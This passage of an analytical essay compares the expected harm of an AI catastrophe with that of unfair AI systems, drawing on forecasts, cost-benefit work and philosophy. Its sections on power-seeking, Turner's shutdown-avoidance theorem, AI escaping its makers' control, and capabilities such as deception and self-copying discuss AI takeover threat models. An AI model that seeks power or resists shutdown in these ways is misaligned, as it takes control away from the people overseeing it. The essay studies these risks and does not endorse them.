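Moderate differences of this kind can compound. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, gets an overall chance of 26 percent. Someone who gives each step 50 percent gets 1.6 percent. The overall chances differ by a factor of about 17, although neither person considers any single step unlikely.

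Researchers would normally settle such a dispute by checking whose past predictions were right. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, asks forecasters to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that this is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who considers 10 percent "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

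Forecasts about nearer events offer only indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. On AI, experts have done better than superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

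That is a reason to give more weight to the panel's rapid scenario and less to the superforecasters' low figures from 2022. It doesn't show that the concerned experts are right about the danger, since a person can predict AI's capabilities well and still misjudge what AI will do with them. The panel's 2 percent is a reasonable starting point for the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2050. For someone who expects AI to match the best humans by 2030, an estimate closer to 5 percent is more reasonable.

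### What history can and cannot show

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* estimates one for mass deaths from any cause, using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters. It counts events that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population in less than a decade. There have been 11 since 1500, or about one every 50 years.

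The rate for events as large as those in the forecasting tournaments is less certain. It comes from a curve fitted to the list, on which an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as common. On this curve, an event that kills 10 percent of humanity has a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year, or about once every 500 years. Events that kill 300 million people today would be about 2.7 times as common as those that kill 800 million.

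These figures have clear weaknesses. The number of recorded catastrophes rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because records improved. Catastrophes became much rarer after about 1960, and better food production may have reduced the long-term danger of famine.

Still, the historical rate is a useful check on the forecasts. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of at least one such event by 2050 is a little under 5 percent, close to the expert panel's forecast of 4.2 percent for a catastrophe from any cause. The experts attribute about half of that risk to AI, which implies that they think the older dangers have become less threatening.

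AI's share can't be estimated from history, because AI has never caused such an event and no new technology has directly caused one. But *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that AI has features in common with past causes of catastrophes. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, as pathogens do, and AI systems could coordinate and seek power, as armies do. These similarities are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they aren't enough to estimate AI's share.

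### The case against power-seeking AI

Many arguments for loss of control rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. An AI that wants to cure cancer can do more with money and computers, and it can do nothing if someone switches it off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual defenses of this idea do not support the conclusion people draw from it.

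Thorstad, a philosopher, distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore try to get power. The third is that they will try to get so much power that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which does not follow from the other two. For example, Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

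A common reply is that engineers might fail to give AI such scruples. Researchers have seen many small failures of this kind. When they rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals, but says this is far from enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is no threat to anyone. He also thinks the examples of failure depend on very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

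Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. In the best-known attempt, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) defined an agent's power in a situation *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward the agent gets in its present situation, and V*(*s*) is the largest total reward it could collect from then on, including R(*s*). The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E means the average over all the rewards the agent might have. Power is thus the ability of an agent to do well in the future, whatever its goals.

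Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options give an agent at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards. A shut-down agent has only one option, staying off. Suppose an agent can end up off, doing task A forever, or doing task B forever. If every order of preference is equally likely, being off comes first in two of the six possible orders. With nine tasks instead of two, it comes first only one time in ten, so most possible preferences favor staying on.

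Thorstad objects that nobody draws an AI's preferences at random. A man deciding whether to help an old woman across the street could rob, blackmail or murder her instead. Adding more crimes to his options doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't give him random values. Training also favors some values over others, though imperfectly.

He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless activities, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. Counting options would then predict that most agents choose this network. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much alike, then counting options is a poor way to predict what agents do. Finally, an agent that avoids being shut down need not take over the world to do so.

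These objections mean that the theorem doesn't prove AI is dangerous, but they don't mean that the danger is small. Thorstad shows that certain arguments fail to establish that a wide range of AI systems would try to disempower humanity. A catastrophe might need only one such system, if it were powerful enough and others could not stop it. His paper also doesn't address the other routes to catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to obtain a pathogen, which don't require an AI that seeks power.

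### The case that AI depends on people

Soon after the public warning about extinction in May 2023, Richards and colleagues accepted that superintelligence might be possible and asked how it could kill everyone. They argued that one species usually wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligent system would have as much reason to preserve humanity as humans have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

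That would change only if machines ran the whole chain of production, from mines to chip factories and power stations. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, and each major step, which they call a checkpoint, would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. An AI might instead manipulate people into building what it needed, but the researchers think the best defense is to tackle the scams and misinformation that AI already produces.

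*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* partly supports them, concluding from past extinctions that a species rarely wipes out another on which it depends for its own spread. But dependence protects humanity only while it lasts. Even then, an AI would need to keep alive only the people it depended on, so it could kill a tenth of humanity and still have enough workers to run its power stations.

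Dependence also doesn't protect against people who misuse AI. Richards and colleagues themselves call mass death from such misuse a real possibility. But they consider extinction by a superintelligent system acting on its own very unlikely, and they compare prioritizing that risk to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else.

### The skeptics and the systems of 2026

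GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Thorstad describes it as far from the best model available. A newer model would very likely give the same sensible answer about tumors. But that answer shows only that a model can identify the right choice, not that the model would act on it when working alone for days on a task it had been trained to finish. Finding that out would require observing what such systems do.

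The pessimists partly agree with Thorstad about present systems. Hubinger describes the risk from existing models as "low," according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’*. His estimate concerns future systems that might improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control. Thorstad expects more capable systems to understand human wishes better and go wrong less often, while Hubinger says Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Evidence from today's models cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides consider those models unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

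The essay by Richards and colleagues has held up less well. They described the AI of 2023 as easily fooled and prone to basic errors of logic, and their argument relied on progress being slow enough for people to react at each stage. Since then, AI has become much better at working on its own, at hacking and at AI research. Harford mentions that hackers recently used a language model in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Machines still cannot run mines and chip factories without people, so the argument that AI depends on humans holds for now, but it is less reassuring about the next 25 years than it was in 2023.

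Some evidence also suggests that checkpoints can work. Anthropic voluntarily held back a model called Mythos. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered an end to foreign nationals' access to two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A government can therefore act before a disaster, though this order came after the company had released the models. Some members of the expert panel expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything kills a tenth of humanity. That is plausible for accidents and cyberattacks, which can start small, but a highly contagious engineered pathogen might kill that many people without a smaller disaster first.

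Franzen, a journalist who rejects the fear of extinction, believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This is the weakest of the skeptical arguments, since intelligent people have often killed others while understanding that their lives had value. Franzen adds that people would have comparably powerful, friendly AI systems to help them fight back, which is a better argument if no single system gets far ahead. But he also thinks people who use AI to hurt and kill others are a much greater danger than AI acting alone. So a skeptic who gives a machine takeover a one-in-a-thousand chance still needs a separate estimate for engineered pandemics and war before estimating the chance of AI catastrophe as a whole.

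## Does the larger expected harm settle which to work on first?

Many people who would put preventing a catastrophe ahead of making AI fair rely on multiplication. Even a low probability gives a large expected toll when hundreds of millions of lives are at stake. Written out, the argument from scale runs as follows:

1. An AI catastrophe would kill hundreds of millions of people.
2. The chance of one in the next decade or so is low but not negligible.
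3. Deaths and lesser losses, such as a wrongly refused job, fit on one scale and add up across people.
4. Measured this way, the expected harm of an AI catastrophe is greater than that of unfair AI.
5. People should work first on whichever problem has the greater expected harm.
6. Therefore, people should work on preventing an AI catastrophe before they work on making AI fair.

Some philosophers deny that losses to different people add up like this. But the argument fails even if they do, because step 5 is false.

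### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. They are round numbers, not estimates.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills 800 million people in the next ten years, and that each victim loses 40 years of life. The expected harm is 0.01 × 800 million × 40, or 320 million life-years. The 1 percent is close to the expert panel's forecast of 2 percent by 2050, or about 0.8 percent a decade.

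Suppose also that unfair AI systems reach 200 million people and harm 5 percent of them each year, and that each person harmed loses the equivalent of 0.05 life-years, or about 18 days. The total is 500,000 life-years a year, or 5 million over the decade. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 64 times as large.

The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe at which the two totals are equal:

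The two expected harms are equal when the probability of an AI catastrophe is *p* = (harm from unfair AI) / (deaths × years lost per death) = 5 million / 32 billion ≈ 0.016%, or 1 in 6,400.

The table shows how this figure moves when one or two of the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Harm from unfair AI over ten years (life-years) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | 0.016% (1 in 6,400) |
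| Catastrophe kills 300 million | 5 million | 0.042% (1 in 2,400) |
| Catastrophe kills all 8 billion people | 5 million | 0.0016% (1 in 64,000) |
| Unfair AI harms 0.85% of those it reaches, not 5% | 850,000 | 0.0027% (1 in 38,000) |
| Unfair AI reaches 2 billion people | 50 million | 0.16% (1 in 640) |
| Unfair AI reaches 2 billion people and costs each victim six months | 500 million | 1.6% (1 in 64) |

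The 0.85 percent comes from the rough calculation for the American health score.

At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, unfair AI has the larger expected harm only in the last row. That row assumes that unfair AI harms 100 million people every year, about 200 times as many as Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal harmed in total, and takes half a year of life from each of them. Some victims of those scandals lost far more than that, but most lost much less. The example also favors the case for fairness because it counts every wrong that AI systems commit and subtracts none of the wrongs that human officials or recruiters would have committed in their place.

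Even some skeptics give probabilities that reach the break-even level. The skeptical group in the 2024 study of 22 people gave a 0.12 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.016 percent a decade, which equals the break-even probability for 800 million deaths. If the catastrophe they had in mind would kill everyone, their figure is ten times the break-even probability.

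Step 4 of the argument therefore holds for most published forecasts, if life-years are an acceptable measure. It doesn't hold for someone who puts the chance at one in a million, as a person who thinks the danger is imaginary might.

### What one more budget would achieve

Suppose a government could spend a sum of money to cut unfair outcomes by 10 percent over the decade, saving 500,000 life-years. To do as much good, the same sum spent on reducing the risk of catastrophe would have to lower the chance from 1 percent to about 0.9984 percent, a relative cut of about 0.16 percent.

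If the money could achieve a larger cut than that, it would do more good spent on catastrophe. If it could achieve only half that cut, the government should spend it on fairness, even though the catastrophe's expected harm is 64 times as large.

The less likely a catastrophe is, the larger the share of the risk the money would have to remove. That share is 1.6 percent at a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe and 10 percent at the break-even probability.

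Nobody could observe a 0.16 percent cut in the risk of catastrophe, even if making one sounds easy. If a research grant lowered the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9984 percent, the world would almost certainly look the same as if the grant had achieved nothing. Some projects might raise the risk, for example if better control of a model led its maker to release a more powerful one. The effects of fairness work are often easier to check, as they were when the manufacturer corrected its health score. That makes the benefit more certain, but not necessarily larger.

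### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists commonly estimate how much good an extra dollar would do by multiplying three factors. Scale is the good that would come from solving 1 percent of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1 percent increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources. Another $1 million is a 1 percent increase if the world already spends $100 million a year on a problem, but only a 0.01 percent increase if it spends $10 billion.

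Neglectedness matters because the first projects usually achieve the most. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives an invented example. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and monitoring waste water for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. For the same reason, it could make sense to switch to fairness after funding the best work on catastrophe, or the other way around.

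The available figures suggest that work on catastrophe gets little money for the size of the danger. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing the risk of global catastrophe from AI at under $100 million a year, but they rely on an estimate for 2020, so the figure is probably too low now. A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that spending is still more than 1,000 times below the best level, which it puts at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States alone. The post is an AI-assisted summary of someone else's research and is weak evidence about current budgets, but even if it overstates the gap tenfold, spending would still be more than 100 times too low.

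Spending on fairness is harder to add up, because courts, regulators and companies' compliance departments do much of the work. Without that total, nobody can say which problem is more neglected.

Tractability is the least certain factor. The research that the forum post summarizes is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a formula for the best share of national income, *s*, to spend on the risk:

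*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

δ is the probability of extinction, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180. Tractability, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With δ at 1 percent and η at only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Jones concludes that spending at least that share of national income could be worthwhile, even without counting future generations.

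His full model gives a much higher answer, 15.8 percent a year for a decade. It assumes that money could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Nobody has measured either number, and the result is sensitive to them. With the other inputs unchanged, Jones's equations imply that the best amount to spend is zero if a year's national income would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk. Jones notes that spending is not worthwhile in some cases, mostly when the risk is low and the methods for reducing it are ineffective.

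Some routes to catastrophe are also more tractable than others. Neither Hinton nor Hubinger could point to a way of controlling machines smarter than people. For engineered pandemics, governments can already buy better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and monitoring for new pathogens. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds it odd that warnings about AI-designed viruses lead people to worry about AI instead of weak public health systems. He argues that if such a virus is feasible, AI may only let someone make it sooner, and defenses against pandemics would help no matter who made it or how.

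That is a good reason to spend some of the money outside the AI field. AI still matters, because if it brings the date forward by ten years, the virus could arrive before the defenses are ready. But the choice between working on AI catastrophe and working on AI fairness becomes more complicated, since the best way to prevent a catastrophe may be to fund epidemiologists.

### A case that counts only people alive now

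Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the one in the worked example.

They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade. Such an event would kill at least five of every nine people, so the average American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying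 in a car accident.

Next they propose a ten-year package of measures against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion, and assume that it would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if only they are counted.

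Most of these choices are deliberately cautious. The 0.1-point cut in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit the evidence about our own and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, but that is also a judgment. On their most cautious figures, the package would not be worth its cost if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

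The evidence is firmer for the pandemic measures, which account for most of the cost. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

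AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the package. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, that $10 billion has to cut it by only about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000, to pay for itself. This seems achievable, but AI has had no equivalent of Covid-19 to test it against.

Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't put catastrophe ahead of fairness, because work on fairness can pass too. Shulman and Thornley mention $100,000 as a possible value for one year of healthy life. At that value, the illustrative program that saves 500,000 life-years from unfair AI is worth $50 billion, and a government that follows cost-benefit analysis should fund it if it costs less. Their method supports spending on both problems until the next project on either would cost more than it is worth. A ranking matters only when there is too little money for every project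 that passes the test.

### Price's principle and Pascal's mugging

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price thought the editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management, which he states in *Big bang, low bar* (2024): the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

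Hospitals and courts already follow this rule. An emergency room treats many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts require strong proof, and so acquit some guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid.

Price illustrates the danger of neglecting the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals warned that the cold could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them.

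Price suggests a stricter standard than the shuttle's for a danger to the whole species. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Anyone who dismisses the danger would therefore need to be extremely confident that it is not real. Price thinks few of the experts who dismiss it have allowed for the chance that they are wrong.

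Critics can reply that a rule like this would also justify absurd choices. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over five dollars. Even if the chance that the threat is real is only one in a billion, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so under the rule you should pay. If tiny probabilities of vast harms count in full, anyone can control what everyone else does by inventing a big enough harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

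Price answers first that, in practice, people have to consider who is raising the alarm, and that those raising it here include leading scientists in the field. Price's second and more important answer is that the probabilities these scientists give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny." The second answer is sound for most published forecasts, since people take a 1 percent chance of dying seriously in medicine and would never accept it from an airline.

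A version of the problem returns, though, when we consider how much any one contribution changes the risk. In the worked example, a whole government budget needs to change the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 64,000, and one researcher's share of that would be much smaller. Someone choosing a career might reasonably wonder whether to give up a near-certain benefit to others for such a slim chance of making the difference. But a lot of useful safety work is like this. An aircraft inspector will probably never prevent a crash, yet inspections as a whole save many lives. The inspector differs from someone who pays the mugger because there is evidence that inspections have some effect, so the case for AI safety work again depends on showing that it is tractable.

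Price's rule is about which dangers deserve attention and doesn't rank them. He wants the same community to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and calls the recent polarization unnecessary.

### Is fairness more urgent?

On May 30, 2023, the day the one-sentence public warning about extinction from AI came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most of the warning's signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could predict. Existing systems, they argued, were already doing concentrated harm that people could reduce without a breakthrough. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work of handling the AI it has.

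They argued that if the industry leaders who had signed believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. They also argued that if the leaders did not believe this, the danger was less pressing than the leaders implied.

The main reply is that urgency depends on when the chance to prevent a harm runs out, which can be long before the harm occurs. To stop an outbreak early, researchers must develop a vaccine before it starts, even if it is ten years away. In the worked example, delaying the fairness program by a year loses about 50,000 life-years. Delaying the catastrophe program by a year loses nothing if the same work would be as effective later, but it could lose far more than 50,000 life-years if companies build dangerous systems in the meantime. Price makes a related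 point, quoting two researchers who warn that today's decisions about a technology can heavily constrain later choices.

The assumption that the danger is a long way off has also become harder to defend. Christiano now fears an irreversible loss of control in the near future, though Chivers reports that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. His change of mind doesn't show that he is right, but it means that Lazar and colleagues' description of what the worried experts believe no longer fits some of the most prominent ones. The first half of their dilemma has become more uncomfortable for the companies, since people who work there now say the danger is close and the companies are still building AI.

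Their argument about institutions has held up better over time. A regulator that can demand records from a welfare agency or test a hiring tool gains skills it could use on more dangerous systems. The wrongs of unfair AI also continue until people deal with them, and some of Robodebt's victims are still waiting for compensation.

People who expect superintelligence soon sometimes give another reason to let present problems wait. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the hope that a superintelligent system, once safely under control, will solve humanity's other problems. If so, solving the control problem would also solve bias. This is a gamble on a technology that does not exist, and it would not help people who lose a home or a job before the technology arrives. It also assumes that whoever controls the system will want to use it fairly.

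### Counting future people

So far, the totals have included only people alive today. Many longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, also count the people who will never exist if humanity dies out. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this idea in 1984, and Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* uses it as a starting point. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity might last for millions of years.

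The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. In the worked example, counting all these people would lower the break-even probability for extinction from 1 in 64,000 to about 1 in 200 billion.

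Shulman and Thornley accept that future people may matter but think governments can't act on expected-harm totals that include them. A government that did would have reason to cut pensions and medical care, and to build sealed underground colonies whose residents could repopulate the world, for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Voters would not accept this. The government would also have to rank work on unfair AI, and on every other injustice that does not threaten humanity's survival, below almost any measure against extinction.

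Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make the world better, but identifies three errors in how people count those lives.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in one period. Bostrom's seemingly trivial change of a millionth of a percentage point would require people to make every future century about 100,000 times safer than this one, which nobody alive today knows how to do. For humanity to have even that small a chance of surviving for a billion years, the risk of extinction must stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15 to 20 percent.

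The second is to ignore other dangers. If people prevent an AI catastrophe, something else may still wipe out humanity soon afterward. With a constant risk *r* in every century, the expected number of future centuries is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … ≈ (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent per century, humanity's expected future is only four centuries. This cuts one popular estimate of future lives, which assumes ten billion people per century for 500 million years, from 5 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁰.

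The correction can change a policy decision. Two biosecurity researchers, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, analyzed a $250 billion program that would reduce biological risk by 1 percent. In one of their models, the program cost $18 to $50 per life-year saved. Thorstad recalculated the figure with a total risk of 20 percent per century and got $7,100 to $20,000. When he also assumed that the program would lower the risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100.

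Oddly, this means that people who think humanity is in great danger should, in many cases, place less value on reducing that danger, as Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose each century holds ten billion lives, and people cut this century's risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The cut is worth a billion lives in expectation if the risk per century is 1 percent, but only 50 million if it is 20 percent, because at the higher risk humanity would probably go extinct sooner even if it survived this century.

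The third error is to assume that the population will stay near the most the Earth, or the galaxy, could support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the average is well below the two or so needed to keep a population steady. If fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, according to one projection, even if nothing ever wipes humanity out.

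Longtermists can answer that the risk may not stay constant. Humanity might pass through a dangerous period and then become very safe, perhaps by settling other planets, and Thorstad acknowledges that this would restore much of the value. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, quotes the researcher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Even a 1 percent chance of a future with 5 × 10¹⁶ lives adds 5 × 10¹⁴ to the expected total, more than 10,000 times the 4 × 10¹⁰ in Thorstad's calculation. The disagreement is then about whether a small chance of an enormous future should dominate the total, which is the same problem as in Pascal's mugging.

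Thorstad's corrections matter less to the comparison with unfair AI than to longtermism. They don't change the calculation for people alive today. Even with the corrected figure of 4 × 10¹⁰ future lives, the loss from extinction would be several times larger than the deaths of eight billion living people. Most future people would still be born after an AI catastrophe that killed 800 million, so their lives are a strong reason to prevent extinction but a much weaker reason to prevent a disaster from which humanity recovers.

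### Digital minds

Anyone who counts future beings must also decide which beings count. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that one answer, total utilitarianism, could lead people to accept the disaster they set out to prevent. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, no matter whose it is.

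Hendrycks starts from the possibility that AI systems will be able to feel pleasure and pain. If they could feel much more pleasure than people do, and far more of them could exist on the same resources, a total utilitarian would have reason to give them nearly all resources. Bostrom and Shulman call such beings "super-beneficiaries." Hendrycks describes a compromise in their work that gives these beings 99.99 percent of resources and leaves 0.01 percent for humans.

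He also describes a distinction that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes drew between "x-risk," a threat to all intelligent life that began on Earth, and "hx-risk," a threat to humans in particular. If blissful machines replaced humanity, the hx-risk would have come true, but little would have gone wrong in terms of x-risk. Hendrycks fears that some utilitarians at AI companies would accept a risk of human extinction, though he doesn't claim they want it. They might, for example, release AI systems they considered wise after voters had decided to keep humans in charge. As evidence that such views exist, he cites the researcher Andrew Critch's own estimate, which isn't a survey result, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

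Commenters on an effective altruism forum raised several objections in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One was that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because machines might feel nothing or might suffer. An AI that escaped its makers' control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, which might produce no well-being for anyone. One commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked them too. Others criticized his alternative, Eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of those closer to a person. By one commenter's reading, it gives a family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

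These replies show that a utilitarian need not welcome extinction, but they mostly depend on uncertainty about what machines will feel. They would be much weaker for someone who became confident that AI systems were happy. The case for preventing a catastrophe is safer when it rests on the people who would die, because their deaths are a loss whether or not anything replaces them. Counting only those people gives a smaller total, but it is still very large in both the worked example and Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

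## Can unfair treatment and death be measured on one scale?

In the argument from scale, a wrongly refused job and a death count as different amounts of the same thing. Researchers have tried to rate such different harms side by side, but some philosophers deny that any common scale can capture what is wrong with treating people unfairly.

### Five levels of severity

The most direct attempt is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from biased decisions to AI-designed weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous answers in between. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw the group's ratings and comments and could revise their own.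 Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The researchers described every level in ten columns, covering injuries, money, privacy, democracy and other matters. Three of the columns are paraphrased below.

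| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalized discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression or apartheid-like conditions |
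| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression at global scale |

Each row treats different kinds of harm as equally severe, such as apartheid-like conditions and the deaths of up to a million people. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, told experts to use the highest level it reached in any column. Robodebt would count as severe because the Australian government wrongly collected several hundred million US dollars, although the two suicides that the Royal Commission linked to the scheme would alone make it only substantial.

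### The ratings

The experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that "dangerous capabilities" would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new precautions were taken. This category covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, help design weapons or copy themselves. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0 percent, and 18 of the 24 risks were at least 10 percent. When the experts assumed new precautions, their two highest estimates fell to about 12 percent each, but all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

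Two of the categories cover most fairness harms. MIT defines unfair discrimination as unequal treatment by AI, often based on race, gender or another sensitive characteristic. Unequal performance means a system works less well for some groups than for others. Neither was among the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with precautions, so the experts gave each a 5 to 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm in that scenario. On these figures, dangerous capabilities are at most about two and a half times as likely as discrimination to cause a catastrophe, a much smaller gap than the 64-fold difference in the life-year example.

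The experts' written comments help explain why the gap is so small. One wrote that governments and organizations are "actively choosing to use AI to discriminate at scale," and gave the treatment of Uyghurs and Palestinians as examples. The same expert thought that even with precautions, discriminatory AI would kill at least 100 people in five years, and that it would be hard to keep losses from biased decisions about jobs, insurance and loans below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that rate adds up to $100 billion, the financial threshold for a catastrophe.

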